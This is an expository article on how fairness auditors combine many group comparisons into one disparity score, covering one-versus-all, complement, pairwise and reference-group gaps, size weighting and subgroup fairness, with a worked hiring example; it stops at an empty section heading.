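# Reducing many group comparisons to one fairness score: one-versus-all, pairwise and complement comparisons, weighting by group size, and subgroup fairness

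## What the score is built from, and the example used throughout

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions about matters like job interviews, loans and bail differ between groups of people, such as men and women or people of different races. An auditor usually starts by computing a rate for each group, such as the share of its applicants that a hiring tool selects, and then compares the rates. A disparity score summarizes the differences between them in one number. On most such scores, zero means that every group has the same rate, and a larger number means that the rates are more unequal.

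Two groups give only one difference in selection rates, so there is little to combine into a score. New York City bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains a worked example of such an audit, in which the tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants and 555 of 1,181 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.480 and 0.470, a difference of 0.010. The audit also sorts applicants into seven categories of race and ethnicity, with selection rates from 0.44 to 0.52, and into fourteen combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, with rates from 0.41 to 0.52. Since K groups form K(K−1)/2 pairs, two groups give one difference, four give six, seven give 21 and fourteen give 91.

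In New York, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category, and the employer publishes the resulting "impact ratios", one per category, without combining them. Many other people want a single number, mostly for practical reasons.

Developers reduce many group comparisons to one score partly because they have to choose among models. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, drew bar charts of the accuracy of three imaginary spam filters, broken down by the writer's age and language. Even with three filters, it is hard to tell from the bars which one treats the groups most evenly, and a developer tuning a neural network may have hundreds or thousands of candidates to rank. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, had the same difficulty with two models that guess a person's profession from a biography. They laid out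 each model's results by demographic group and profession, and found it "far from clear" which model was fairer until someone decides how to summarize the table.

A limit also needs a score to apply to. Practitioners commonly pick a tolerance, write it ε, and accept any model whose score falls below it, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, describe. The best-known limit in hiring is the American four-fifths rule, under which a ratio of selection rates should be no less than 0.8. In New York's worked example the lowest impact ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race and ethnicity, but 0.789 among the combinations. So an auditor who held the lowest ratio to the four-fifths standard would pass the tool on each attribute separately and fail it on the two together. (Not by much: the 0.789 belongs to Native American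 or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. An eighth would have raised the ratio to 0.90.)

The legal basis for these limits is changing. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is moving to rescind. In July 2026 the National Law Review projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, and in October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. European law has never had an official score. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but as Grazioso and colleagues point out, it does not specify how to measure bias, so the choice is left to providers, standards bodies and those who interpret discrimination law.

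Training also requires reducing the list of comparisons to one number, because a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to make a single quantity small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents SAFER, a method that adds a fairness penalty to the ordinary training objective. The main part of the penalty is an average, over all subgroups, of roughly the part of each subgroup's disparity that chance could not explain. The paper also defines a closely related average for ranking finished models.

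### The terms

A *group* is a set of people who share a value of a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age band, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A *subgroup* is a group defined by more than one protected attribute, such as women over 60. The literature often calls single-attribute groups "marginal" and subgroups "intersectional", as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) does. Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. New York's two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity make fourteen combinations, and splitting each into five age bands would make seventy.

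Auditors accept the extra work of checking combinations of attributes because equal treatment on each attribute separately does not guarantee equal treatment on them combined. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Their remedy, gamma-subgroup fairness, limits each subgroup's disparity, weighted by the subgroup's size.

The *base measure* is the quantity that the auditor computes within each group before comparing the groups. Lum and colleagues call this the "base metric" and call the score that summarises it across groups the "meta-metric". The separate terms are useful because people often call both a "fairness metric". Most audits of tools that give a yes-or-no answer use one of three base measures.

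The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the tool selects. In an example from New York's rule, 100 Hispanic women apply for a position and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40/100, or 0.40. When selection rates are equal across groups, the tool satisfies *statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity.

The *true positive rate* and the *false positive rate* bring in the truth about each person, in so far as anybody knows it. The true positive rate is the share selected among those who deserved selection, and the false positive rate is the share selected among those who did not. Suppose that 50 of the 100 Hispanic women could in fact have done the job, and that 30 of these 50 were among the 40 whom the tool selected. Then the true positive rate is 30/50 = 0.60. The other ten interviews went to women from the unqualified 50, so the false positive rate is 10/50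 = 0.20. In symbols, let Ŷ = 1 when the tool selects a person, Y = 1 when the person deserves it, and let g stand for the group. The three base measures are

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g), \qquad P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, g), \qquad P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\, g).$$

"Positive" here means the outcome the tool is meant to detect, which may be bad for the person. The best-known false positive rates concern COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

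The choice of base measure matters even before the comparisons are summarised. Selection rates can be calculated without knowing who deserved selection, which helps when the true outcomes are missing or when past prejudice has shaped the records of them. But as Grazioso and colleagues observe, a tool that makes no mistakes will generally violate statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, because the share of people who deserve selection is rarely identical in every group. Such a tool does have equal true and false positive rates across groups. Their example is a doctor, who has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women if the illness is more common in one sex.

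*Prevalence*, written p, is a group's share of the population under audit. Clinicians use the same word for the share of people who have a disease, and papers on fairness in medicine sometimes need both meanings. The *gap* is the absolute difference between two values of the base measure, in the same units as that measure. A gap of 0.10 in selection rates means ten more people selected out of every hundred, but it doesn't show which side did better.

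### Four steps from groups to a score

Papers and software libraries contain a great many disparity scores, and most arrive as a finished formula with a name of its own. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, took them apart and found that a wide range of them consist of four interchangeable pieces. To build a score, one

1. chooses which pairs of groups to compare;
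2. computes a base measure for each group in those pairs;
3. compares the two values in each pair, for example by subtracting or dividing;
4. reduces all the comparisons to one number, for example by taking the largest or the average.

They write the whole recipe as

$$F_{\text{bias}} = \bigodot_{(S_i, S_j)\, \in\, C} \big( F(S_i) \oslash F(S_j) \big)$$

where C is the collection of pairs, F is the base measure, ⊘ is whatever operation compares two values, and ⊙ is the *reduction*, the rule that turns the list of comparisons into a single value. The notation looks heavier than it is. The two circled symbols are blanks for the user to fill in.

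Take an old and simple measure, the Calders–Verwer gap, whose name comes from a 2010 paper by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer. It is the absolute difference between the selection rate of a group and the selection rate of everyone outside that group. To fit it into the scheme, let the group be the men in New York's example, so that everyone outside it is the women. The collection C holds every ordered pair that these two sets can form: men with men, men with women, women with men, women with women. The base measure is the selection rate, 0.480 for men and 0.470 for women. The comparison is plain subtraction, and it gives 0, 0.010, −0.010 and 0. The reduction is the maximum, so the score is 0.010, the figure that a single subtraction gave before. (Taking the maximum over both orders does the work of the absolute value bars, since one of the two orders always comes out positive or zero.)

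That is a roundabout way to subtract two numbers, but now each piece can change while the others stay put. Replace subtraction with one minus the ratio of the two rates, keep the other three pieces, and the result is the measure behind the four-fifths rule, which comes to 0.021 for the same men and women. Replace the selection rate with the false positive rate and the result is a standard measure of unequal error. The impact ratios that New York requires fit most of the scheme too: the pairs are each category with the most selected one, the base measure is the selection rate and the comparison is division. There is no fourth step, which is why employers there publish a column of figures and not a score. (The fit is slightly awkward, because the auditor has to compute the rates before knowing which category is the most selected, and so which pairs to form.)

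With two groups, most of these choices make no practical difference. There is only one sensible pair, the maximum and the average of a single gap are the same number, and the main remaining choice is whether to express the gap as a difference or a ratio. With more groups, the choices matter. Each group may be compared with every other group, with everyone outside it, or with the whole population, itself included. The score may be the maximum or the mean of the resulting gaps, and the mean may or may not give larger groups more weight. Lum and colleagues found five summaries in use across papers and open-source tools, and added a sixth, the variance.

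Krasanakis and Papadopoulos include a sample report from FairBench, the Python library in which they implemented the scheme, that shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. For one set of predictions, the largest gap in selection rates is 0.209 when the library compares groups with each other and 0.139 when it compares them with the whole population. The corresponding gaps in true positive rates are almost the same, at 0.056 and 0.051. The effect of the choice therefore also depends on the data, so a fixed conversion factor can't correct for it afterwards.

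### The running example

A small table makes these effects easy to check by hand. A company runs 1,000 applications through a screening tool. Each applicant belongs to exactly one of four groups, A, B, C and D. The arithmetic is the same whether the letters stand for four races, four age bands or four subgroups such as younger and older women and men.

| Group | Applicants | Prevalence (p) | Selected | Selection rate |
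|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 300 | 0.50 |
| B | 250 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.40 |
| C | 100 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.30 |
| D | 50 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1.00 | 435 | 0.435 |

The overall selection rate is the average of the four group rates with each rate weighted by prevalence:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.435.$$

The overall rate sits between the rates of A and B because those two groups supply 850 of the 1,000 applicants. A plain average of the four rates, which ignores group size, would be 0.325. Group D has by far the lowest rate. If the tool had selected D's members at the overall rate, it would have selected about 22 of them instead of 5. D is also the smallest group, so the example is useful for showing how differently D affects a score that weights groups by size and one that weights them equally.

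Defensible disparity scores for this table include 0.40, 0.335, 0.078 and 0.039. All four are calculated correctly from the same 1,000 decisions, yet the largest is about ten times the smallest. If the company had set its tolerance ε at 0.10, the tool would fail on the first two scores and pass on the last two. The scores differ in whether the auditor compares a group with another group or with the whole population, whether comparisons involving larger groups count for more, and whether the auditor reports the largest result or an average.

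## How to choose which groups to compare

In the hiring example, the scores of 0.40 and 0.335 are both largest gaps, and both concern group D. An auditor gets 0.40 by comparing D with group A, and 0.335 by comparing D with all 1,000 applicants, including the 50 in D.

Let $r_g$ be the selection rate of group g, $r$ the rate of the whole population, and $r_{\text{rest}}$ the rate of everyone outside g. An auditor with K groups has four usual options.

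| Comparison | Gap | Number for K groups | K = 4 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | $\lvert r_g - r \rvert$ | K | 4 | 14 |
| Complement | $\lvert r_g - r_{\text{rest}} \rvert$ | K | 4 | 14 |
| Pairwise | $\lvert r_g - r_h \rvert$ for every two groups g and h | K(K−1)/2 | 6 | 91 |
| Fixed reference group | $\lvert r_g - r_{\text{ref}} \rvert$ | K−1 | 3 | 13 |

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives the last three counts and calls the complement comparison "one against the rest". One-versus-all is about as old. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) includes a ratio called "elift", which divides a group's rate by everybody's rate, and one called "slift", which divides it by the rate of the others. The names are easy to mix up, so it helps to check in the formula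 whether the comparison rate includes the group itself.

For the hiring example, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Group | Selection rate | Rate outside the group | Gap against all | Gap against complement | Gap against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.338 | 0.065 | 0.1625 | – |
| B | 0.40 | 0.447 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.453 | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.40 |

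The six pairwise gaps are 0.10 (A and B), 0.20 (A and C), 0.40 (A and D), 0.10 (B and C), 0.30 (B and D) and 0.20 (C and D).

### The whole population or everyone else

The one-versus-all gap and the complement gap are the same quantity on two scales. The overall rate is an average of the group's rate and the rate outside it, weighted by prevalence:

$$r = p_g\, r_g + (1-p_g)\, r_{\text{rest}}.$$

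Subtracting both sides from $r_g$ gives

$$r_g - r = (1-p_g)\,(r_g - r_{\text{rest}}).$$

So the one-versus-all gap is the complement gap times the share of the population outside the group. For D that share is 0.95, so the two gaps are almost equal. For A it is 0.40, so a complement gap of 0.1625 shrinks to a one-versus-all gap of 0.065. A's gap shrinks this much because A supplies 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so the overall rate it is compared with mostly reflects A's own rate.

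This can change which group looks worst or best treated. A ranks second by complement gap, just ahead of C, but third by one-versus-all gap, with a gap less than half of C's. Since rates lie between 0 and 1, a one-versus-all gap also can't exceed $1-p_g$, so A's could not pass 0.40 even if the tool selected every member of A and nobody else.

Group sizes in real data can be just as lopsided. In *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023) split Adult, a standard dataset of about 45,000 income records, by race, sex and age. Older white men make up 50.54% of the records and young Black women 1.23%. Comparing each group with the whole dataset (one-versus-all) rather than with everyone outside the group (its complement) would shrink the gap by roughly half for the men and by about 1.2% for the women.

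Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare each group with its complement, which they describe as common practice. They say that using the whole population instead typically makes a minimal difference, especially for small groups. The formula shows that this is true for small groups but not for a majority group.

The distinction matters most when someone copies a definition along with its threshold. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, define subgroup fairness with one-versus-all gaps. Ferrara and colleagues restate the definition with complement gaps, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) does the same but also omits the size weight. If the weight is kept, switching to complement gaps barely affects a group like D but multiplies A's weighted gap by 2.5. A model could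 therefore satisfy the original condition and fail the restated one at the same threshold.

(The formula also works for true and false positive rates, provided $p_g$ is the group's share of the people who enter the rate. For the false positive rate, that means its share of those who did not deserve selection.)

Another weakness of the overall rate is that it changes with the mix of applicants. Suppose next year A sends 400 applicants and D sends 250, and the tool selects from each group at the same rate as before. The overall rate falls from 0.435 to 0.355, and D's one-versus-all gap falls from 0.335 to 0.255, although D's members are no more likely to get an interview. D's complement gap barely changes, from 0.353 to 0.34, and its gap against A stays at 0.40. *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language*, an analysis of patient care, rejected the total population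 as a reference point because it did not account for population shifts over time.

The complement also has a fault, because it lumps unlike groups together. Everyone outside B includes A, which has a higher selection rate than B, and C and D, which have lower ones. These differences partly cancel, so B's complement gap is 0.047 even though every other group's rate differs from B's by at least 0.10. With three equally large groups at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle group's complement gap is zero. Its one-versus-all gap is also zero, because that gap is the complement gap multiplied by a scaling factor.

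### An argument for one-versus-all, from skin tone

Skin tone varies continuously, so somebody has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. The usual Fitzpatrick scale divides it at fixed points into six categories. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) instead choose the comparison first and use it to find the groups that show the most disparity. They compute every group's signed gap under each possible division, take the variance of those gaps across the population, and keep the division with the highest variance.

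They first give the complement gap as a typical measure and then adopt one-versus-all. Their argument starts from a definition: a model is fair if its output does not depend on the group, which means that each group's rate equals the overall rate. The quantity $r_g - r$ is the departure from that equality. It also makes the algebra easier, because signed one-versus-all gaps, weighted by prevalence, always average to zero. In the hiring example,

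$$0.60(0.065) - 0.25(0.035) - 0.10(0.135) - 0.05(0.335) = 0.$$

The variance is then just the weighted sum of squared gaps, $\sum_g p_g (r_g - r)^2$. With two groups, let π be the prevalence of one of them and d the gap between their rates. By the formula above, the one-versus-all gaps are $(1-\pi)d$ and $-\pi d$, and the variance comes to

$$\pi(1-\pi)^2 d^2 + (1-\pi)\pi^2 d^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\,d^2.$$

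The factor π(1−π) is largest when the groups are equal in size. This keeps the search from splitting off a very small part of the population just because a few people in it had unusual results, as Shilova and colleagues wanted.

The definition alone doesn't settle the matter, because a group whose rate equals the overall rate also has the same rate as its complement.

All four comparisons define perfect equality the same way and differ only in how they measure departures from it. A more solid advantage of comparing each group with the overall rate is that the weighted average of the gaps is zero, whereas the same average of complement gaps is 0.053 in the hiring example. With two groups, however, the variance of the complement gaps is $4\pi(1-\pi)d^2$, where $\pi$ is one group's share and $d$ is the difference between the two groups' rates. This is exactly four times the variance of the gaps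 from the overall rate, so the search would pick the same cut with either comparison.

Shilova and colleagues tested the method on 84,602 photographs of women from the CelebA collection, using a classifier that predicts whether annotators labelled a face "attractive". (They acknowledge that the label is biased and chose it for illustration.) With six groups, the variance was 0.078 on the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.092 with the boundaries their method chose. Because the method searches for high variance, this increase is expected, and a second experiment provides stronger evidence. They used each set of groups to correct the classifier, then measured how strongly its predictions still depended on skin tone. The measure fell from 0.126 to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick groups and to 0.039 with theirs, while accuracy fell from 0.793 to 0.782 and 0.781 respectively. This is good evidence for fitting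 the boundaries to the task, but it reveals little about the merits of one-versus-all comparison, because the experiments changed only the boundaries.

### Every pair

Pairwise comparison avoids both an overall rate skewed toward the majority and the blending of unlike groups. It also gives the largest worst-case gap. When the groups divide up the whole population, the overall rate and the complement's rate are averages of group rates, so neither can be further from D's rate than the most distant group's rate is. This is why D's gap rises from 0.335 against the overall rate to 0.353 against the complement and 0.40 against A.

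The largest pairwise gap is at most twice the largest one-versus-all gap. For example, the gap between A's rate and D's is the gap between A's rate and the overall rate plus the gap between the overall rate and D's, or 0.065 + 0.335 = 0.40. Neither part can exceed the largest one-versus-all gap. In the sample report from Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, the two figures for selection rates differ by a factor of 1.5.

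The drawback is the length of the list. Fourteen groups produce 91 gaps, and each group appears in 13 of them. One badly treated group can therefore fill much of the list. In the example, D is in three of the six gaps, including the two largest. The list also doesn't show how many people each gap involves. The gaps between A and C and between C and D are both 0.20, but the first involves 700 applicants and the second 150.

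Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, keep the sign of every pairwise difference because an absolute gap doesn't show which group was favored. They consider identifying the favored and disadvantaged groups an essential part of an audit. Their score is the largest signed difference over all ordered pairs, which equals the highest rate minus the lowest. An auditor who wants only this score therefore needs just the K group rates and one subtraction.

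### A fixed reference group

Comparing every group with the same reference group keeps the list short, but choosing the reference is difficult. With A as the reference, the gaps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. A reader who knows the signs of these gaps can find the rest by subtraction. For example, B and D differ by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit, offer three choices: the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the base measure, or a historically favored group. In the hiring example A is both the largest group and the one with the highest selection rate, but D has the lowest value. Aequitas divides each group's rate by the reference group's and accepts ratios between a chosen τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8 and A as the reference, the ratios are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and B just passes. With D as the reference they are 5,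 4 and 3, and every group fails. (The lowest value makes more sense as a reference for false positive rates, where low is good.)

The best-off group is an appealing standard because it represents a level others could attain, as Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013) say in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*. The four-fifths rule also uses the most favored group, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. But the best-off group may be tiny. If ten people from a fifth group applied and the tool selected seven of them, the standard would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and A's gap would go from 0 to 0.20.

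Picking the groups with the highest and lowest observed rates after seeing the data also causes a statistical problem. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods to Construct Confidence Intervals and Fiducial Intervals* points out that these rates may be biased estimates of the true ones, and that fixing the two groups in advance avoids this. The patient-care analysis chose non-Hispanic White patients partly because they were expected to provide the largest subset of data, whereas the best-off group was likely to be small for some diagnoses. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) also fixes its reference group in advance and compares other groups' true positive rates with that group's.

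Comparing every other group with a fixed reference group makes the reference group's treatment the norm. If the tool treats that group unusually well or badly, every gap reflects that.

### Differences and ratios

An auditor can divide rates instead of subtracting them, but the choice of comparison still matters. D's rate is 0.20 times A's and 0.23 times the overall rate. A group's rate divided by the overall rate can't exceed $1/p_g$, so large groups again have a low maximum, which is 1.67 for A.

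Differences and ratios respond differently when all the rates change together. If the company halves every group's selection rate, the gap between A and D falls from 0.40 to 0.20, while the ratio stays at 0.20. A company can therefore improve a difference-based score by hiring fewer people from every group. If every rate instead rises by 0.10, the gap stays at 0.40 and the ratio rises to 0.33.

Ratios are sensitive to small changes when rates are near zero. In the Adult data, 9 of the 555 young Black women earn more than $50,000 a year, a rate of 0.016. If one more of them did, any ratio with that rate as the numerator would rise by a ninth, but the difference between that rate and another group's would change by less than 0.002. When the numerator is zero, the ratio is zero whether the other group's rate is 0.01 or 0.90. The ratio is undefined if the denominator is zero.

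The value of a ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor families in 43 low- and middle-income countries. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. Similarly, if a tool selects 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.98, which looks excellent, but the second group is rejected twice as often. The difference in rates is 0.02 whether the auditor counts selections or rejections.

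A high overall rate limits how large the difference between groups can be. Houweling and colleagues show that when half the population is rich, half is poor and 90% of everyone gets a service, the difference can't exceed 20 percentage points and the ratio can't exceed 1.25. A tool that selects nearly everybody will therefore have small gaps in selection rates however it treats its groups. Scores from tools with very different overall rates are hard to compare, so an auditor should report the overall rate next to the score.

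### Groups that overlap

So far each applicant has belonged to one group. But people have a sex, a race and an age, so an auditor who checks attributes both separately and together will count the same person in several groups. New York's two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity and fourteen combinations make 23 groups, which give 23 one-versus-all comparisons and 253 pairs. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, calculate that M yes-or-no attributes give 2M single-attribute groups, $2^M$ full combinations, and $3^M$ groups in total if the auditor also includes partial combinations and the population as a whole. For five attributes, that is 10, 32 and 243.

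One-versus-all and complement comparisons still work when groups overlap, because any group and its complement split the population in two, whatever other groups exist. The formula connecting the two gaps also still holds. But the overall rate need not equal the prevalence-weighted average of all the group rates, a rule Yang and colleagues state for groups that do not overlap and together cover everyone. The signed gaps therefore need not average to zero.

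Pairwise comparisons are more awkward because the two groups can overlap. Roy and colleagues imagine a model that flags suspected drug traffickers among 100 people in custody. It flags 30 of the 60 men and 30 of the 60 Black suspects, so the gap between men and Black suspects is zero. But 40 Black men, including all 30 who were flagged, are in both groups, so their results cancel. The gap therefore compares only 20 white men with 20 Black women, none of whom the model flags. Comparisons with a reference group can have the same problem. In the kidney-disease study, a patient can belong to both the reference group and a group compared with it.

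Comparing a group with a larger group that contains it is a one-versus-all comparison within the larger group. For example, the gap between women over 60 and all women is smaller than the gap between women over 60 and younger women, and the proportional reduction equals the share of women who are over 60.

### Which comparison suits which question

Harper and colleagues give an example where the choice of reference point decides whether a policy reduced inequality. Four people have health scores of 10, 8, 4 and 2, and a policy changes them to 9, 9, 4 and 2. Measured from the best-off person, the gaps shrink from 2, 6 and 8 to 0, 5 and 7, so inequality has gone down. Measured from the average, which is 6 before and after, the distances add up to 12 each time, so inequality is unchanged. If the analyst sets aside the person at 10 as an anomaly and measures from the second-best, the two least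 healthy people have fallen further behind.

One-versus-all suits a regulator who wants to know how far each group's results depart from those of applicants in general. A complement comparison tests whether members of a group fare differently from non-members, which is closer to what a person alleging discrimination would ask. An auditor needs pairwise comparisons to find the two groups that the tool treats most unequally. A fixed reference group is right when there is a standard that the other groups ought to reach and the auditor can defend it before seeing the results.

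## How to weight comparisons by group size

An auditor who compares each group in the hiring example with the whole population gets a gap of 0.065 for A, 0.035 for B, 0.135 for C and 0.335 for D. To average these four numbers, the auditor has to decide how much each one counts. D has the largest gap but only 50 applicants, while A has 600.

### Equal weights and prevalence weights

With equal weights, each gap counts for a quarter and the average is 0.1425. With prevalence weights, the auditor multiplies each gap by its group's share of the population (0.60 for A, 0.05 for D), and the average falls to 0.078.

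| Group | Gap against all | Gap × 1/4 | Prevalence | Gap × prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.065 | 0.01625 | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| B | 0.035 | 0.00875 | 0.25 | 0.00875 |
| C | 0.135 | 0.03375 | 0.10 | 0.0135 |
| D | 0.335 | 0.08375 | 0.05 | 0.01675 |
| Total | | 0.1425 | 1.00 | 0.078 |

The equal-weight average, 0.1425, is the average distance from the overall selection rate when one of the four groups is chosen at random. The prevalence-weighted average, 0.078, is the average distance for the group of an applicant chosen at random from the 1,000. Group D accounts for 59% of the equal-weight average and 21% of the prevalence-weighted one.

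A accounts for exactly half of the prevalence-weighted average because it is the only group above the overall rate. Signed gaps weighted by prevalence add up to zero, so A's weighted gap of 0.039 equals the combined weighted shortfalls of B, C and D. To select every group at 0.435 without changing the total of 435 selections, the company would have to take 39 selections from A and give 8.75 to B, 13.5 to C and 16.75 to D. Each of those selections counts twice in the score, once in A's gap and once in the receiving group's gap, which makes 78 per 1,000 applicants.

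The prevalence-weighted average can't exceed 2r(1−r), where r is the overall selection rate. It reaches this maximum only if the tool selects everybody in some groups and nobody in the others. In the hiring example, the maximum is 0.49.

### Weights for pairs

For pairwise comparisons, the natural size weight is the product of the two groups' prevalences. If an auditor picks two applicants at random, putting the first back before picking the second, the chance of getting one from A and then one from B is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is the weight on the gap between A and B. The table also includes the weight 1 − |p_i − p_j|, which some auditors will see in software documentation.

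| Pair | Gap | Product of prevalences | Gap × product | 1 − difference in prevalence | Gap × this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| A–C | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| A–D | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.45 | 0.180 |
| B–C | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| B–D | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.00375 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| C–D | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
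| Total | | 0.2825 | 0.04625 | 4.20 | 0.860 |

The products add up to 0.2825 rather than 1 because the list has each pair in only one order and because two random applicants often come from the same group. An auditor can therefore report three different numbers from the same column. The total of the weighted gaps is 0.04625. Doubling it to count both orders gives 0.0925, the average gap between the groups of two random applicants. Dividing the total by 0.2825 gives 0.164, the average gap when the two applicants come from different groups. With equal weights, the mean of the six gaps is 0.217.

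The weight 1 − |p_i − p_j| comes from Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, who wanted a single formula that would reduce to the prevalence weight of Kearns and colleagues for one-versus-all comparisons. It does, because these compare a group with the whole population, which has a prevalence of 1, and 1 − |p_g − 1| = p_g. They present the formula as one feasible option, but for pairs it oddly gives more weight to groups of similar size, however small they are. The gap between C and D (150 applicants) gets a weight of 0.95, while the gap between A and D (650 applicants) gets 0.45. Two groups of ten people each would get the full weight of 1.

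The product is a better candidate for a general formula. It also equals p_g for one-versus-all comparisons, since p_g × 1 = p_g, and it gives small weights to pairs of small groups.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also call their formula a weighted mean but print it as a sum that isn't divided by the total weight. They list each pair in both orders, so in the hiring example the formula gives 2 × 0.86 = 1.72, although no gap between two rates can exceed 1. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.205, close to the equal-weight mean. For the same reason, the printed formula gives 0.156 for one-versus-all comparisons, twice the prevalence-weighted average. Their table of existing measures also lists the fairness conditions of Kearns and colleagues as weighted means, although those conditions limit each subgroup's weighted gap separately.

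For complement comparisons, the product of the two prevalences is p_g(1−p_g). Since the one-versus-all gap is the complement gap times 1−p_g,

$$p_g\,\lvert r_g - r\rvert = p_g(1-p_g)\,\lvert r_g - r_{\text{rest}}\rvert.$$

So an auditor who weights complement gaps by the product p_g(1−p_g) gets 0.078 again. Weighting them by p_g alone gives 0.142, mostly because A's complement gap is 2.5 times its one-versus-all gap. The formula from Krasanakis and Papadopoulos becomes 2 min(p_g, 1−p_g), which is twice the share of the group or its complement, whichever is smaller. The weights are then 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. For complement comparisons, this formula behaves much like the product, because a group and its complement are similar in size only when both are large.

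An auditor could also weight each pair by the sum of its two prevalences, so that it counts in proportion to the number of people in it. The mean pairwise gap would then be 0.213. FairLens, another Python library, has a function for the "weighted mean pairwise statistical distance" of a dataset. Anyone who quotes a score with a name like that should check which weights it uses and whether the code divides by their total.

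### Squared gaps give the same answer either way

The choice between one-versus-all and pairwise comparisons disappears if the auditor squares the gaps and uses matching size weights. For groups that divide up the whole population,

$$\sum_g p_g (r_g - r)^2 = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, (r_i - r_j)^2 .$$

To prove it, expand both sides. On the left, the prevalences add up to 1 and the weighted average of the group rates is r, so

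$$\sum_g p_g (r_g - r)^2 = \sum_g p_g r_g^2 - 2r\cdot r + r^2 = \sum_g p_g r_g^2 - r^2 .$$

On the right, summing over every ordered pair counts each pair twice, so the sum needs a factor of one half:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j p_i p_j\,(r_i^2 - 2 r_i r_j + r_j^2) = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i p_i r_i^2 - 2r^2 + \sum_j p_j r_j^2\Big) = \sum_g p_g r_g^2 - r^2 .$$

In the hiring example, the one-versus-all terms are 0.002535, 0.000306, 0.001823 and 0.005611. The pairwise terms are 0.0015, 0.0024, 0.0048, 0.00025, 0.001125 and 0.0002. Both lists add up to 0.010275. This sum is a variance, the same measure that Shilova and colleagues used to place the boundaries between skin tones. Its square root, 0.101, is in the same units as a selection rate. Because the two sums are equal, an auditor with fourteen groups can get the size-weighted result for all 91 pairs by adding fourteen one-versus-all terms.

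Without squaring, the two scores differ, but only within limits:

$$\sum_g p_g \lvert r_g - r\rvert \;\le\; 2\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j \lvert r_i - r_j\rvert \;\le\; 2\sum_g p_g \lvert r_g - r\rvert .$$

For the hiring example, this inequality is 0.078 ≤ 0.0925 ≤ 0.156. The first two values differ because of the groups in the middle. B's signed gap against the whole population is an average of its differences from every group, so the positive differences partly cancel the negative ones. They don't cancel in the pairwise total, so B's contribution rises from 0.00875 to 0.02125. A and D each contribute the same amount to both totals, because all the other groups lie on one side of them.

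### The group Gini

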